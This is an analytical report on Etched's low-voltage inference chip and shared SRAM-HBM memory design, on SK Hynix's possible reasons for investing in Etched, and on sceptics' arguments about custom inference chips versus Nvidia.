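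### What the low voltage costs

Low voltage saves a lot of energy, but it has several drawbacks that help explain why other AI chips don't already use it. Engineers have studied it for years under the name near-threshold computing. Etched lists the measures that make LVI possible but doesn't explain them, so matching them to these drawbacks takes some guesswork.

Slow transistors require more chip area, as the sixteen units in the example show. Partly for this reason, *Synthesis of signal processing algorithms with constraints on minimal parallelism* (2025) concludes that near-threshold circuits will not be worthwhile in low-power specialized chips in the near future. It also notes that design software supports them poorly and that low voltage causes errors that take extra circuits to correct. The paper covers small signal-processing chips, which often have little work to do and can save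 energy by finishing quickly and switching off. A data center chip runs around the clock, so the extra area is more likely to be worthwhile.

Extra math units help only if they stay busy. A single large array can waste much of its capacity on a small matrix. Etched's list includes "splittable math arrays", and Pope describes a similar idea at MatX, large arrays of multiply-and-add units that can also act as several small ones. Etched also lists new algorithms for tiling, which divides a big calculation into blocks that fit the arrays, and for scheduling, which decides when each block runs so that units don't wait for data.

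Manufacturing variation also matters more at low voltage. If a transistor's threshold voltage is slightly high, it makes little difference at 0.8 volts but a large one at 0.4 volts. In simulations by Maras and colleagues, allowing for this variation lowered the safe clock speed by 23% at 0.5 volts and by a third at 0.4 volts. All the units in an array share a clock, so one slow unit can limit the speed of the whole array.

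Nadeem, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *Dynamic Slack-Aware Clocking for Near-Threshold Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)*, measured how much time this wastes. In their simulation of over 500,000 operations, around 80% finished within the normal clock period, most of them with about a third of the period to spare. The slowest 15% to 20% overran it, and an ordinary design would have to slow the clock for every operation to accommodate them. They propose predicting from the numbers involved which operations will be slow and giving only those more time. Their best predictor reduced the model's accuracy by about 1% on average and took 13% more area. The "circuit techniques" on Etched's list presumably address the same problem, though Etched has not said how. Maras and colleagues suggest retraining models to avoid the calculations most likely to fail, but it would be hard for Etched to ask this of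 customers who bring their own models.

The remaining problem is that a chip running at a lower voltage needs more current for the same power. Power is voltage times current, so a 1,000-watt chip draws 1,250 amperes at 0.8 volts and 2,500 at 0.4. Doubling the current through the same wiring quadruples the power lost there as heat and doubles the voltage lost along the way. A loss of 40 millivolts out of 0.8 volts is 5%, while 80 millivolts out of 0.4 volts is 20%, enough to slow the transistors badly or cause errors. Sudden bursts of activity briefly pull the voltage down further.

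Three of Etched's measures address this directly: power delivery networks (the wiring that distributes current across the chip), new designs for the voltage regulators that supply the current, and advanced packaging. Placing the regulators closer to the chip shortens the path the large current has to travel. Scheduling could also help by keeping the arrays from all starting work at once.

Etched also designed its own cold plates, the metal blocks through which liquid coolant carries heat away. The chip can still produce as much heat as a GPU, because the design uses the energy LVI saves to do more arithmetic. Keeping the temperature even across the chip would also reduce one source of variation in speed.

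LVI remains possible despite these difficulties, but they are why Etched had to design so much of the rack itself. They are also why a company that sold only chips, and left others to power and cool them, would struggle to use the same approach.

### Cluster Scale Memory

Memory limits decode speed, so faster arithmetic does little to help. Etched's second invention, Cluster Scale Memory (CSM), combines SRAM and HBM and lets many chips share their SRAM. It is meant to offer the speed of SRAM with the capacity of HBM.

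Etched has not published how its chips divide data between SRAM and HBM. According to SiliconANGLE, the most important data usually goes in SRAM and the rest in HBM. For a language model, that would mean keeping most of the weights and KV caches in HBM, and using SRAM for data the chips need soonest or most often, such as the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next.

How much more SRAM could hold depends on how many chips share it. If each chip had 500 MB, as Groq's does, a group of 64 would have 32 GB, less than a quarter of what Llama 3 70B needs. A group of 1,000 would have 500 GB, enough to store the weights of a trillion-parameter model at half a byte each, with no room left for the caches. Etched mentions "thousand-chip scale-up domains", meaning groups of chips connected closely enough to work on one model as a single machine, but it does so in an invitation to job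 applicants rather than a product description. Sachidananda writes that the shared SRAM is significantly larger than that of modern GPUs, but doesn't give a number.

The links between the chips largely determine how useful the pool is. A chip can read its own SRAM at full speed, but it can receive data from another chip only as fast as the link allows. It is therefore usually better to leave the weights in place. Each chip reads its own slice of a layer and does its part of the calculation, and then the chips exchange the results, which are much smaller than the weights. All the chips read at once, so their bandwidths add up, but none can start the next step until the exchange is complete.

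An illustrative calculation shows how much this delay matters. Take Llama 3 70B, with 140 GB of weights and 80 layers, spread over 64 chips that each read 8 TB per second from HBM. Reading the weights takes

140 GB ÷ (64 × 8,000 GB per second) ≈ 0.27 milliseconds

In a common way of splitting a model, the chips exchange results twice per layer, or 160 times per token. Ignoring everything else, the speed for one user would be as follows:

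| Delay per exchange | Memory bandwidth per chip | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | 8 TB per second | 1.07 ms | 930 |
| 5 microseconds | 16 TB per second | 0.94 ms | 1,070 |
| 1 microsecond | 8 TB per second | 0.43 ms | 2,310 |

With the slower links, doubling the memory bandwidth raises the speed by only about 15%, while shortening the exchanges to one microsecond multiplies the speed by 2.5. This supports Etched's view that chips with HBM fall short of SRAM speeds because of their interconnects as well as their memory. It also explains why Etched, in describing its own interconnect, lists low latency (quick delivery of a message) before high bandwidth. Adding more chips makes the problem harder because every exchange then involves more of them.

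Sachidananda mentions custom communication protocols and "SerDes stacking" as part of the solution. SerDes circuits convert the many parallel signals inside a chip into a few very fast ones to send to another chip, where matching circuits convert them back. Neither Sachidananda nor Etched explains what stacking them involves.

Etched contrasts CSM with several alternatives. It argues that chips with only SRAM have less memory and less arithmetic capacity, because SRAM takes up space that arithmetic units could use. Another approach stacks DRAM on top of the processor, as the startup d-Matrix planned to do with a chip called Raptor, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Stacking greatly shortens the distance data travel, but it puts the memory in the path of the processor's heat, and DRAM loses its contents faster when it is hot. A fault in either part can also ruin the whole stack. Etched says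 it avoids these problems, as well as the cost and unreliability of optical links, which carry data between chips as light.

These comparisons are reasonable, but a hybrid design also has drawbacks. Etched still has to buy HBM and connect it to each chip, and the SRAM still takes space from the many arithmetic units that LVI requires. MatX also combines SRAM and HBM in a chip it announced in February. In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Pope claimed that the chip has the low latency of SRAM and the long-context support of HBM. If Etched has an advantage here, it is probably the interconnect.

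Outsiders cannot judge that yet. Etched has not disclosed how much SRAM or HBM each chip has, the bandwidth of either, the speed and delay of its links, or how many chips the first product joins into one domain. It also has not named its HBM generation or supplier. In 2024 it wrote that it had secured enough HBM from "top vendors" for its first year of production, but that was for Sohu. For LVI, it has not disclosed the actual voltage, clock speed or peak arithmetic speed. Etched has promised more performance data, but for now its claims of leading throughput and latency rest largely on its own tests and those of early customers.

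### The first chip

Etched has a working chip. TSMC manufactured it with N4P, an improved version of its five-nanometer process, and the first version, called A0, worked well enough for Etched to put it into production. Raghuram and Wang describe such "first-pass silicon" as rare even for established companies. A serious error would have forced Etched to correct the design and wait months for new chips. Schechter and Lorenzi (2026), whose firm led Etched's first funding round, recall in *Announcing Etched's Series C, led by Sequoia at $10.3B* that industry insiders had repeatedly told them Etched would not achieve first-pass silicon.

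Sequoia adds that the chip is "full-reticle", meaning about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print in one exposure, and that Etched had a first cluster running a range of models within 40 days. Raghuram and Wang say this took under two months, compared with an industry norm of six to nine.

This is impressive for a company that had never made a chip, and it answers the simplest doubt about LVI, whether the circuits would work at all. It is weaker evidence about cost, because chips vary and a few good ones are enough to build a first cluster. To ship racks by the thousand, Etched needs most of the chips on every wafer to reach the intended clock speed at low voltage. It has not published its yield, the share of chips that do. On a chip this large, with so many arithmetic units that could be too slow, a poor yield could cancel much of what LVI saves.

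## The case for a memory maker to own part of a chip startup

SK Hynix has not publicly explained why it bought shares in Etched. But in 2026 it published a good deal about why it invests in AI companies generally, and its other stakes show how it tends to use them. This evidence makes some reasons for the Etched investment more likely than others, though it doesn't prove any of them.

### The $10 billion investment company

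On 28 January 2026, SK Hynix (2026) announced its American investment company under the provisional name AI Company. In a longer explanation, SK Hynix argued that memory, rather than computing power, now causes much of the delay in AI systems. Its customers were therefore trying to make whole systems more efficient instead of improving one chip at a time. SK Hynix wanted to help design those systems, not only supply parts for them.

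SK Hynix built the new investment company out of Solidigm, a California maker of storage drives for data centers. Solidigm came from a business that SK Hynix had bought from Intel for $8.8 billion. The storage business moved into a new subsidiary, and the old legal entity became the investment company. Jo (2026) reported in November, in *SK hynix puts Chey Tae-won at helm of $10b US AI investment*, that the company now has a permanent name, Hyaico Corp. Its chairman is Chey Tae-won, who also chairs SK Group, the conglomerate that SK Hynix belongs to.

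SK Hynix promised up to $10 billion, which Hyaico draws on through capital calls, or requests for money as investments arise. SK Hynix expected to pay out the money by 2030, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share listing. Other companies in the group made smaller promises on similar terms. The Korea Herald's *SK Telecom to invest W738b in SK hynix’s US AI unit* lists $250 million from SK Inc., $380 million from SK Innovation and $477 million from SK Telecom, which brings the total to about $11.1 billion.

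Hyaico began asking for money soon afterwards. SK Telecom signed its agreement in late June and within days disclosed a first payment of 397.1 billion won (about $257 million), due on 23 July (Lee, 2026, *SKT Invests 397.1 Billion Won in SK hynix’s U.S. NAND Subsidiary*). That is more than half of what SK Telecom had promised over four years. If Hyaico asks for money only when it has something to buy, it was planning large purchases by the summer.

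SK Hynix has broadened its description of the intended purchases. In January it named only software as its starting point, by February it had added architecture, and in November Jo reported plans for infrastructure projects such as large AI data centers. Blocks and Files' *SK Hynix to spin Solidigm into new US AI investment vehicle* (2026) inferred that SK Hynix has a simpler commercial aim, which is for the companies Hyaico funds to build SK Hynix memory into their products. SK Hynix has not publicly set that condition, but it said in January that its investments should make its memory business more competitive.

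American securities filings probably show one purchase by Hyaico. 조, in *SK하이닉스, 美 AI 투자법인 'HYAICO' 출범 채비…최태원 직접 지휘*, found the Hyaico name in a report on a large shareholding that SK Hynix filed on 3 November. MarketBeat lists an SK Hynix filing from that day on Penguin Solutions, an American company that builds and manages AI data centers for others. The form is a Schedule 13D, which investors file when they hold more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares. SK Hynix, SK Telecom and Penguin had already agreed in January 2025 to develop data center products together, including new kinds of memory, according to 문 (2025), in *SK하이닉스·SKT·美 펭귄솔루션스, AI 데이터센터 사업협력*.

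No source establishes whether Hyaico or SK Hynix's venture capital team bought the Etched shares. SK Telecom's payment to Hyaico was due the day Etched announced the round, but that may well be a coincidence. The venture team has existed since 2015. It took a new name in September and added AI computing to its targets, according to DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Launches 'SK hynix Ventures' in Silicon Valley* (2026), a company press release. But it has mostly backed early-stage startups, and Etched, valued at $10 billion, is hardly one.

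### The reason given for Semidynamics

SK Hynix's investment in Semidynamics, a Barcelona chip designer, is the closest precedent. Semidynamics attributed the investment to a shared belief that "memory architecture, not compute alone" will determine what inference costs. Heejin Chung of SK Hynix added that memory limits AI workloads and that the industry has invested too little in designing around that limit.

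The same belief could explain an investment in Etched, though only since Etched dropped its 2024 view that arithmetic limits inference.

The two startups handle slow memory in nearly opposite ways. Semidynamics accepts long memory reads and designs its processors to do other work while they wait. It claims that this lets a system hold several times as much memory as a conventional one with HBM, and so serve more users with longer conversations from each rack. Etched tries to shorten the wait by keeping urgent data in a shared pool of SRAM. If Semidynamics is right, inference chips will need a lot of memory, but it can be fairly slow, while Etched's design puts more weight on speed. Owning part of both companies makes sense for a memory maker that wants to find out what chip designers will order, even if it would make little sense for an investor convinced that one design would win.

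Semidynamics is also much less advanced as a business. It had recently sent its first three-nanometer design to TSMC for manufacture, and its other funding included €45 million from public innovation programs. Etched already has a working chip and large signed contracts, so it could become a sizable buyer of memory much sooner.

### Early knowledge of what chips will need

SK Hynix has to decide what to build long before its customers order it. The company began building its first factory in Yongin, South Korea, in February 2025, and the first production space will open in early 2027. SK Hynix aims to double its wafer capacity within five years. Misjudging future demand is expensive, and the company lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023, during the last slump in memory prices.

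SK Hynix says it makes venture investments partly to learn early where technology is heading. According to the release in DIGITIMES, the team has focused on this exploration, which it calls "Tech Sensing", and on finding new lines of business.

SK Hynix could learn from Etched, but might not from a GPU maker, how much HBM traffic a shared SRAM can take over. Etched's engineers must know the amount for their own chip, and it affects which kind of HBM SK Hynix would make. If the SRAM handles most of the urgent reads, the best HBM for such a chip may be a taller stack with more capacity. If it handles only a few, the chip needs faster HBM, as a GPU does.

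However, SK Hynix may not need shares in Etched to learn about its plans. A chip designer has to tell its HBM supplier how much memory it wants, how fast the memory must be, and how the stacks will connect to the processor. SK Hynix is also opening research centers in the United States, China and Japan, partly to study how computing systems are changing. Shares would help most if Etched buys its HBM from someone else, or if SK Hynix wants to see plans before Etched is ready to order memory.

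Etched would also want firm limits on who sees its designs, because SK Hynix develops memory jointly with Nvidia. Some knowledge must already have passed from SK Hynix to Etched, since Etched has hired engineers from SK Hynix. Even so, SK Hynix's own statements support early knowledge more strongly than any other motive. This motive doesn't require a large stake or a successful Etched, since SK Hynix could learn as much from a design that fails.

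### Custom HBM

The DRAM chips in an HBM stack sit on a base die, which passes data between them and the processor. Up to and including HBM3E, SK Hynix made the base die with its own memory technology. That was good enough while the base die did little more than pass signals along. But a DRAM factory specializes in making tiny cells that hold charge, and the transistors it makes are slower than a processor's and have fewer layers of wiring to connect them.

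HBM4 doubled the number of data connections to the processor, so the base die needed faster and denser circuits. SK Hynix therefore turned to TSMC, which makes the HBM4 base die with a logic process, the kind used for processors. 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, '계산하는 HBM' 꺼냈다…AI 추론 성능 최대 5.15배*, explains that a logic process also makes it easier to add complex functions to the base die. Once the base die can do some of a processor's work, the chip designer and the memory maker have to agree on how to divide that work. HBM with a base die built to one customer's requirements is called custom HBM.

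One candidate is the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes and normally sits on the processor. In August 2026 Nvidia presented its own custom HBM, which moves the controller into the base die, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'No permanent friends'*. This frees space on the processor, which Etched could use for the extra arithmetic units it needs to run at low voltage. The space saved might be small, and Etched has not said it plans to do this.

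The base die could also do some of the arithmetic. At a conference in Taiwan in September, Kim Ho-sik, who leads memory systems research at SK Hynix, said this could speed up inference by as much as 5.15 times. Attention is an obvious task to move there, because it reads a lot of data and produces very little. In a conversation of 128,000 tokens, one layer of Llama 3 70B reads about 0.5 GB of keys and values for each new token and produces a result of about 16 KB. If the base die did the calculation, only the result would have to travel to the processor.

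A figure of "up to" 5.15 times is a best case, and the base die still has to read the cache from the DRAM above it. The gain therefore depends on how much faster that internal path is than the link to the processor. Another figure from Kim's talk rests on a demanding assumption. Kim put the KV caches of 1,000 AI agents, each with a context of 32,000 tokens, at 10.5 TB, or half of all the HBM in a rack of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. That works out as

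10.5 TB ÷ 1,000 agents ÷ 32,000 tokens ≈ 330 kilobytes per token

which is the same as for Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024. Newer models with compressed caches need roughly a tenth as much. Computing inside the memory would still save energy on them, but there would be less traffic to save.

#### Why custom HBM ties a customer to its supplier

Ordinary HBM follows an industry standard, so a chip designer can buy it from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron once their products have passed the designer's tests. A custom base die works with only one processor, which may not work without it. To change suppliers, the designer would have to get another company to build and test an equivalent, or redesign the chip. In its prospectus, SK Hynix welcomed the "substantial switching costs" from this kind of close integration and called them a barrier to competitors. Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment &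 Securities, sees memory turning from a commodity into a customer-specific product, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia to partner with LG on humanoid robots, next-gen data centres*.

Whether the memory maker benefits depends on who designs the base die. Nvidia has reportedly asked all three HBM makers to have TSMC make the base dies for its design. Each would then supply DRAM for the same Nvidia-designed part, and Nvidia could still play them off against one another. Kwon Seok-joon, a chemical engineering professor at Sungkyunkwan University, told Korea JoongAng Daily that Korean memory makers need to help design base dies and find custom HBM customers besides Nvidia. A former SK Hynix executive warned that they could otherwise become subcontractors that supply only memory cells.

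Kwon named Google, AMD and Meta as possible customers. A startup would order far less but need more help. Etched already designs its chip and much of its rack, so it would have good reason to let its memory supplier design much of a base die. That could give SK Hynix the design role it risks losing at Nvidia.

The difficulty is volume. Suppose that a custom base die costs $50 million to design, the low end of what Etched estimated in 2024 for a whole custom chip. Suppose also that each processor uses eight stacks of 36 GB. At $15 per GB, the HBM3E price given earlier, a stack costs $540. The cost of the design then adds the following to each stack:

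| Processors built | HBM stacks | Design cost per stack | Compared with the price of a stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80,000 | $625 | 116% |
| 100,000 | 800,000 | $62.50 | 12% |
| 500,000 | 4 million | $12.50 | 2% |

A custom base die would more than double the cost of the memory if Etched built 10,000 processors, but would add little to it if Etched built half a million. At two kilowatts for each processor and its share of the rack and cooling, half a million processors would draw one gigawatt, the scale Etched hopes to approach in 2027. All these inputs are assumptions, but they show that custom HBM makes sense for Etched only if its expansion goes roughly to plan.

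A custom base die could also appear only in a successor to Etched's first chip, which went into production before SK Hynix invested and whose connections to its HBM are already fixed. Neither company has announced work on such a die. Custom HBM is therefore a plausible reason for SK Hynix to get to know Etched early, but nothing public shows that the companies have gone beyond that.

### Financial return

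By September 2026, the SK Hynix venture team's returns exceeded twice the total it had invested since 2015, according to the release in DIGITIMES. The release does not separate cash returns from paper gains. The Etched shares nearly doubled in value on paper in under four weeks.

A much larger investment made the company far more. In 2018 SK Hynix joined a group of investors that bought into Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory and one of its competitors. It put in about 3.9 trillion won in two parts. By the end of March 2026 its books valued them at

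6.6 trillion won + 13.6 trillion won = 20.2 trillion won

or more than five times the original sum. The gain, about $10.7 billion, was larger than everything SK Hynix has promised Hyaico. In its prospectus, SK Hynix gave Kioxia as an example of a minority stake bought to strengthen business relationships. So a strategic purpose and a very good return can go together, and the stated purpose of an investment may not be what makes it worthwhile in the end.

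The financial return on Etched cannot matter much to SK Hynix as a whole, though it may well have helped the team that proposed the deal to justify it. SK Hynix made a profit of $26.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $294 million a day. If it invested $60 million in Etched, an equal share of the round, it spent about five hours' profit. At a valuation of $50 billion, the highest discussed in October, those shares would be worth around $280 million, still less than one day's profit.

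Memory sales could be worth more. In the example above, half a million processors would need about $2.2 billion of HBM, and more at 2026 prices. That is still less than a week of SK Hynix's revenue in early 2026, but the sales could continue with each new generation of chips.

Asia Today read the investment program as an attempt to escape the boom and bust of the memory market. Etched is poorly suited to that, because HBM orders and the value of an AI chip startup would both fall if spending on AI collapsed. The shares would protect SK Hynix better against a change in who makes AI chips, since Etched would gain if customers moved from GPUs to custom chips. But a stake of at most about 1.5% offers very little protection.

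### What influence a small stake can buy

An objection to all these motives is that SK Hynix owns too few shares to choose Etched's memory supplier, make it adopt a custom base die, or insist on seeing its plans, unless it negotiated rights that neither company has disclosed. Etched can raise money without SK Hynix, as it apparently did in August, so it has no financial reason to do what SK Hynix wants. The two companies could also develop memory together under a contract, without SK Hynix owning any shares.

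The best reply is that SK Hynix does not need control. It makes a part that Etched cannot do without, and being an investor makes it easier for its engineers and managers to start discussing the next chip. According to the release in DIGITIMES, SK Hynix credits its venture investments with bringing it new customers and suppliers, through joint technical trials with those companies. The joint project with Semidynamics is another example. Contracts could have achieved the same, but a startup may be more willing to discuss unfinished plans with a shareholder who gains if the plans succeed.

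A large stake could also do harm. SK Hynix tells its customers that it is a "non-competing technology partner", and Nvidia would have reason to doubt this if SK Hynix controlled a rival chipmaker. A holding of about 1% is much easier to explain, especially alongside a stake in another chip designer.

This reply is convincing for early knowledge, since SK Hynix can learn a lot from a friendly relationship and loses little if Etched fails. It is less convincing for custom HBM, where Etched would be committing to one supplier for years and would want good prices and guaranteed deliveries in return. A few shares bought in July would matter little in that negotiation.

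## The case for doubting custom inference chips

Apart from early knowledge, most of what SK Hynix could gain from Etched depends on Etched selling many chips. Sceptics doubt it will, arguing that models may outgrow the design, that Nvidia also makes specialized chips, and that chipmaking needs a lot of money in a market prone to slumps. They also think Etched's orders and valuations are weaker evidence than they seem.

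### Models change faster than chips

*Etched transformer lock-in risk*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, predicts that staying useful across several generations of models will matter more to an inference chip's success than having the best benchmark result on today's leading model design.

That test is hard to pass because chips take so long to make. Etched started in 2022 and shipped its first rack in August 2026, almost 26 months after it announced Sohu. Fractile, a London startup that also began in 2022, expects to deliver its first chips in 2027, according to CzechCrunch's *Místo mozků pro roboty tvoří rychlé čipy pro AI*. Even companies that have already shipped a chip can take years to ship the next one. D-Matrix shipped its first in November 2024, and CNA's *Chip startup d-Matrix to use Nvidia chip-linking tech in AI servers* gives 2027 as the date for racks with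 its new Raptor chip. If buyers then keep their racks for four years, engineers finishing a chip in 2026 have to guess what models will need in 2031, even though developers change their models every few weeks, as Sequoia pointed out.

Inference workloads can outgrow the ones a chip was designed for. Etched's worked example in 2024 was Llama 3 70B with a 2,048-token prompt. In a March 2026 press session transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), Nvidia vice president Ian Buck described AI agents that need models with one or two trillion parameters and 400,000 to 500,000 tokens of context. Buck was describing the most demanding customers, so the comparison exaggerates the trend, but a chip designed around the first workload would be badly suited to the second.

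Growth in model size and context length hurts a finished chip the most, because nobody can add memory to it. At Llama 3 70B's memory use per token, the KV cache takes up 0.7 GB for 2,048 tokens and 132 GB for 400,000. A newer model that compresses its cache tenfold would still need 13 GB for 400,000 tokens, nearly twenty times the amount for 2,048 tokens without compression. The owner can spread the model over more chips, but this costs money and adds communication delays.

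A change of number format does less harm. Developers have moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and each step halves the memory a weight needs. A chip without 4-bit arithmetic may still be able to store weights in 4 bits and convert them before use, but its arithmetic gets no faster. Even Nvidia's Groq 3 chip has this problem, and will get 4-bit arithmetic only in a later version, according to Buck.

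New attention methods are a risk mainly for chips whose circuits are built around older methods, as Sohu's were. Engineers can support new methods on a more programmable chip by writing new kernels.

Etched responds that it no longer depends on one architecture. NeuronFeed's *Etched raises $300M Series C at $10.3B valuation for AI inference chips* makes the broadest claim, reporting that the systems can run any AI model. That flexibility would keep a new architecture from making the chip useless, but the chip might still run that architecture too slowly to be worth buying instead of a GPU. Its memory and links are also as fixed as any other chip's. Still, Sacra expects designs built around lasting problems, such as moving data to and from memory, to age well. By that standard, Cluster Scale Memory is much less risky than Sohu was.

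Old GPUs also give some reason to think that chips go out of date more slowly than the sceptics fear. Nvidia's Hopper generation dates from 2022 and has no 4-bit arithmetic. Yet Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. When computing power is scarce, a chip can earn money even if it isn't especially well suited to the newest models. But a Hopper GPU can also train models or run scientific software, so its owner has more possible customers than the owner of an Etched rack.

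### Nvidia specializes too

Nvidia now sells a set of specialized chips, whereas Etched compares its chip with a GPU that has to do everything. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) lists seven chips in Nvidia's 2026 platform, including a GPU for training and prefill, a CPU to coordinate the work, and the Groq 3 for decode. Nvidia obtained Groq's technology in December 2025 and had Groq 3 racks in full production by August 2026.

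Nvidia also designed a chip for prefill, Rubin CPX, which it announced on 9 September 2025 for tasks with very long inputs, such as working on a large codebase (Nvidia, 2025). According to *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), prefill leaves most of HBM's bandwidth idle, so Nvidia gave the CPX GDDR7, the cheaper memory used on graphics cards.

| | Rubin GPU | Rubin CPX, 2025 design |
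|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 33,300 trillion | 20,000 trillion |
| Memory | 288 GB of HBM4 | 128 GB of GDDR7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 20.5 TB per second | 2 TB per second |
| Operations per byte read | about 1,600 | 10,000 |

For the 4,000-token report from the first section, with each weight stored in half a byte, prefill performs about 16,000 operations per byte of weights read. Counting only these operations and reads, the Rubin GPU would use about 10% of its memory bandwidth and the CPX about 60%. The CPX would do 60% as much arithmetic as the GPU, and Patel and colleagues estimate that its memory would cost a fifth as much. They predicted that every competitor would have to change its plans and develop its own prefill chip.

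Six months later, the CPX had disappeared from Nvidia's presentations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). Buck confirmed that Nvidia had "pulled" it to concentrate on decode, but said it was still a good idea. Buck explained that prefill is easy to divide among processors, so customers could use more GPUs for now.

Then, around the start of September 2026, the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Nvidia had restarted the project. According to 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, production should begin in the first quarter of 2027, with a very different design. The new CPX has 168 GB of HBM4, nearly the computing power of a standard Rubin GPU, and the same maximum power draw of 2,300 watts. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) gives 288 GB of memory, but that is the standard Rubin's figure. 李's total of about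 1.34 TB for a tray of eight chips is consistent with 168 GB each.

For sceptics, this history shows an advantage Nvidia has over Etched. Nvidia can announce, drop, redesign and bring back a specialized chip while still selling GPUs to the same customers, which a startup with one chip cannot do. The new CPX would also arrive in the year Etched hopes to reach gigawatt scale, and would compete for the prefill work that Etched recommends for Low Voltage Inference.

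The same history also supports Etched in one respect, because Nvidia would not design separate chips for prefill and decode if its GPU were the best choice for both. The prediction by Patel and colleagues proved premature, because a competitor that rushed to copy the cheap-memory CPX would have copied a product that Nvidia then withdrew. The revised CPX looks much more like an ordinary GPU, with less memory and slower links, which suggests extreme specialization was less attractive than it first seemed. Etched reached a similar conclusion when it gave up its transformer-only design.

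### Software and prices

Customers have spent years writing and tuning programs for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin* reports that the newest accelerator from AMD, Nvidia's largest rival in GPUs, has 50% more memory than the Rubin GPU and about 20% more bandwidth. Hardwareluxx still doubts that AMD will gain much market share, because customers stay with Nvidia for its software, networking and complete racks. Etched has far less software than AMD.

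Software also makes existing GPUs faster, so the GPU that Etched has to beat keeps improving while Etched builds its racks. Buck said that Nvidia's engineers quadrupled the speed of customers' existing GPUs on models like DeepSeek's between October 2025 and January 2026. The work took 1.2 million GPU hours, which is only about 400 GPUs running nonstop for four months. The staff would be harder for a startup to match. Buck said 400 engineers work on this kind of optimization, which is about the size of Etched's entire staff in June.

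Etched hopes to make up for its smaller staff with AI that writes kernels. Its *From Zero to One* (2026) lists "self-improving kernel agents" among the company's next projects. Nvidia also uses AI-written kernels, so the approach may reduce Etched's disadvantage but not eliminate it.

Etched doesn't need to support everything CUDA does. A large AI company runs a few models on a huge number of chips, so it can justify months of engineering to adapt those models to new chips if the chips are cheap enough. Anthropic already uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and CzechCrunch reports that Anthropic has also agreed to buy from Fractile. Software is therefore a strong reason for small customers to doubt custom chips, but a rather weak one for the largest.

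Nvidia also has room to cut its prices. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so on average it spent about $25 to make what it sold for $100. It could halve its prices and still keep a margin of about 50%. That cut would eliminate the advantage of an Etched rack that produced tokens for 40% less than a GPU rack. Etched can reply that such high margins make room for a competitor, and that Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while it sells everything it makes. Lior Prosor, an investor at the venture fund Deep33, told Observer that Nvidia may lose some of the inference market. But Google and Microsoft, which have their own AI chips, continue to buy Nvidia's. Nvidia's new Rubin systems brought in almost $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments, about ten times what Etched has raised in total.

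### Capital and the chip cycle

Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, calls chips "notoriously capital-intensive and cyclical". A chip company must pay for years of design before it sells anything, then for manufacturing capacity and memory before customers pay for the finished product. MatX and the investment firm Coatue have discussed a joint venture worth billions of dollars, partly to finance memory purchases.

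Cerebras, which makes each inference chip from a whole silicon wafer, listed successfully but then lost much of its market value. It went public on 14 May 2026 at $185 a share and rose about 68% on the first day. According to AktienCheck's *Cerebras Aktie verliert fast 14 Prozent* (2026), its highest closing price was $311.07 and its lowest was $81.71, on 5 November. On 4 December the shares fell almost 14% to $110.55, 40% below the listing price, after a report that OpenAI, which accounts for most of Cerebras's orders, was missing its internal revenue targets.

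The fall doesn't prove that the chips are bad. AktienCheck's *Cerebras Aktienanalyse* (2026) reports that Cerebras's third-quarter revenue rose 55% to $210.8 million, although the company lost $161.2 million. Early shareholders also became free to sell in November, which may have lowered the price. Nvidia's shares fell too. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026) puts them about 29% below their October peak on 11 November. But the fall does show how quickly investors can change their minds about a company with a working product and growing sales. Etched plans to build factories with investors' money, so a similar loss of confidence could stop its expansion even if its chip performed well.

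Etched also has a lot of company. These startups raised money in the second half of 2026:

| Startup | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Tenstorrent | $1.5 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Etched | $1 billion | $21 billion |
| Fractile | nearly $800 million | about $6.5 billion |
| OLIX | $312 million | $3.3 billion |
| Volantis | $88 million | – |

A sixth company, Euclyd, raised at least $100 million, which brings the total to about $3.8 billion. The four published valuations add up to $37 billion. For comparison, Cerebras expects about $950 million in adjusted revenue for 2026. AI Central's *Some Assembly Required* calls Tenstorrent's valuation "a bet on the category" because the company has not publicly named any customers.

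Darian Shirazi of the venture firm Gradient told Newcomer that these companies "probably will all do well" because spending on data centers is rising so fast. Higher rents for old GPUs also suggest that demand currently exceeds supply. But startups funded during a shortage deliver their chips years later, when demand may be different. Fractile's first chips, d-Matrix's new racks, Nvidia's revised CPX and most of Etched's planned expansion are all due in 2027. There may be room for all of them if demand keeps growing, but if it pauses, they will have to compete on price just as their bills for factories and memory come due.

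Venture investors can profit either way if they buy early enough. Benchmark first invested in Cerebras in 2016, and its original stake was worth 20.5 times its cost at the listing. Anyone who bought at the listing price and held had lost 40% by early December. SK Hynix invested in Etched at a price between those extremes, after the chip worked but before the first delivery.

### What the orders and valuations prove

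Park called it unusual that Etched had signed over $1 billion in contracts before shipping a rack, even in a market where customers often commit early. But TNW described the commercial base as "real but thin".

Signed contracts can differ widely in how firmly they commit a buyer. A reservation holds a place in the queue, and the buyer can usually cancel it at little cost. A framework agreement sets prices and an expected volume, but the buyer owes money only for what it later orders. A firm purchase order obliges the buyer to pay, though normally only if the racks arrive on time and pass agreed tests. A take-or-pay contract is the strictest, because the buyer must pay for an agreed amount whether or not it uses it.

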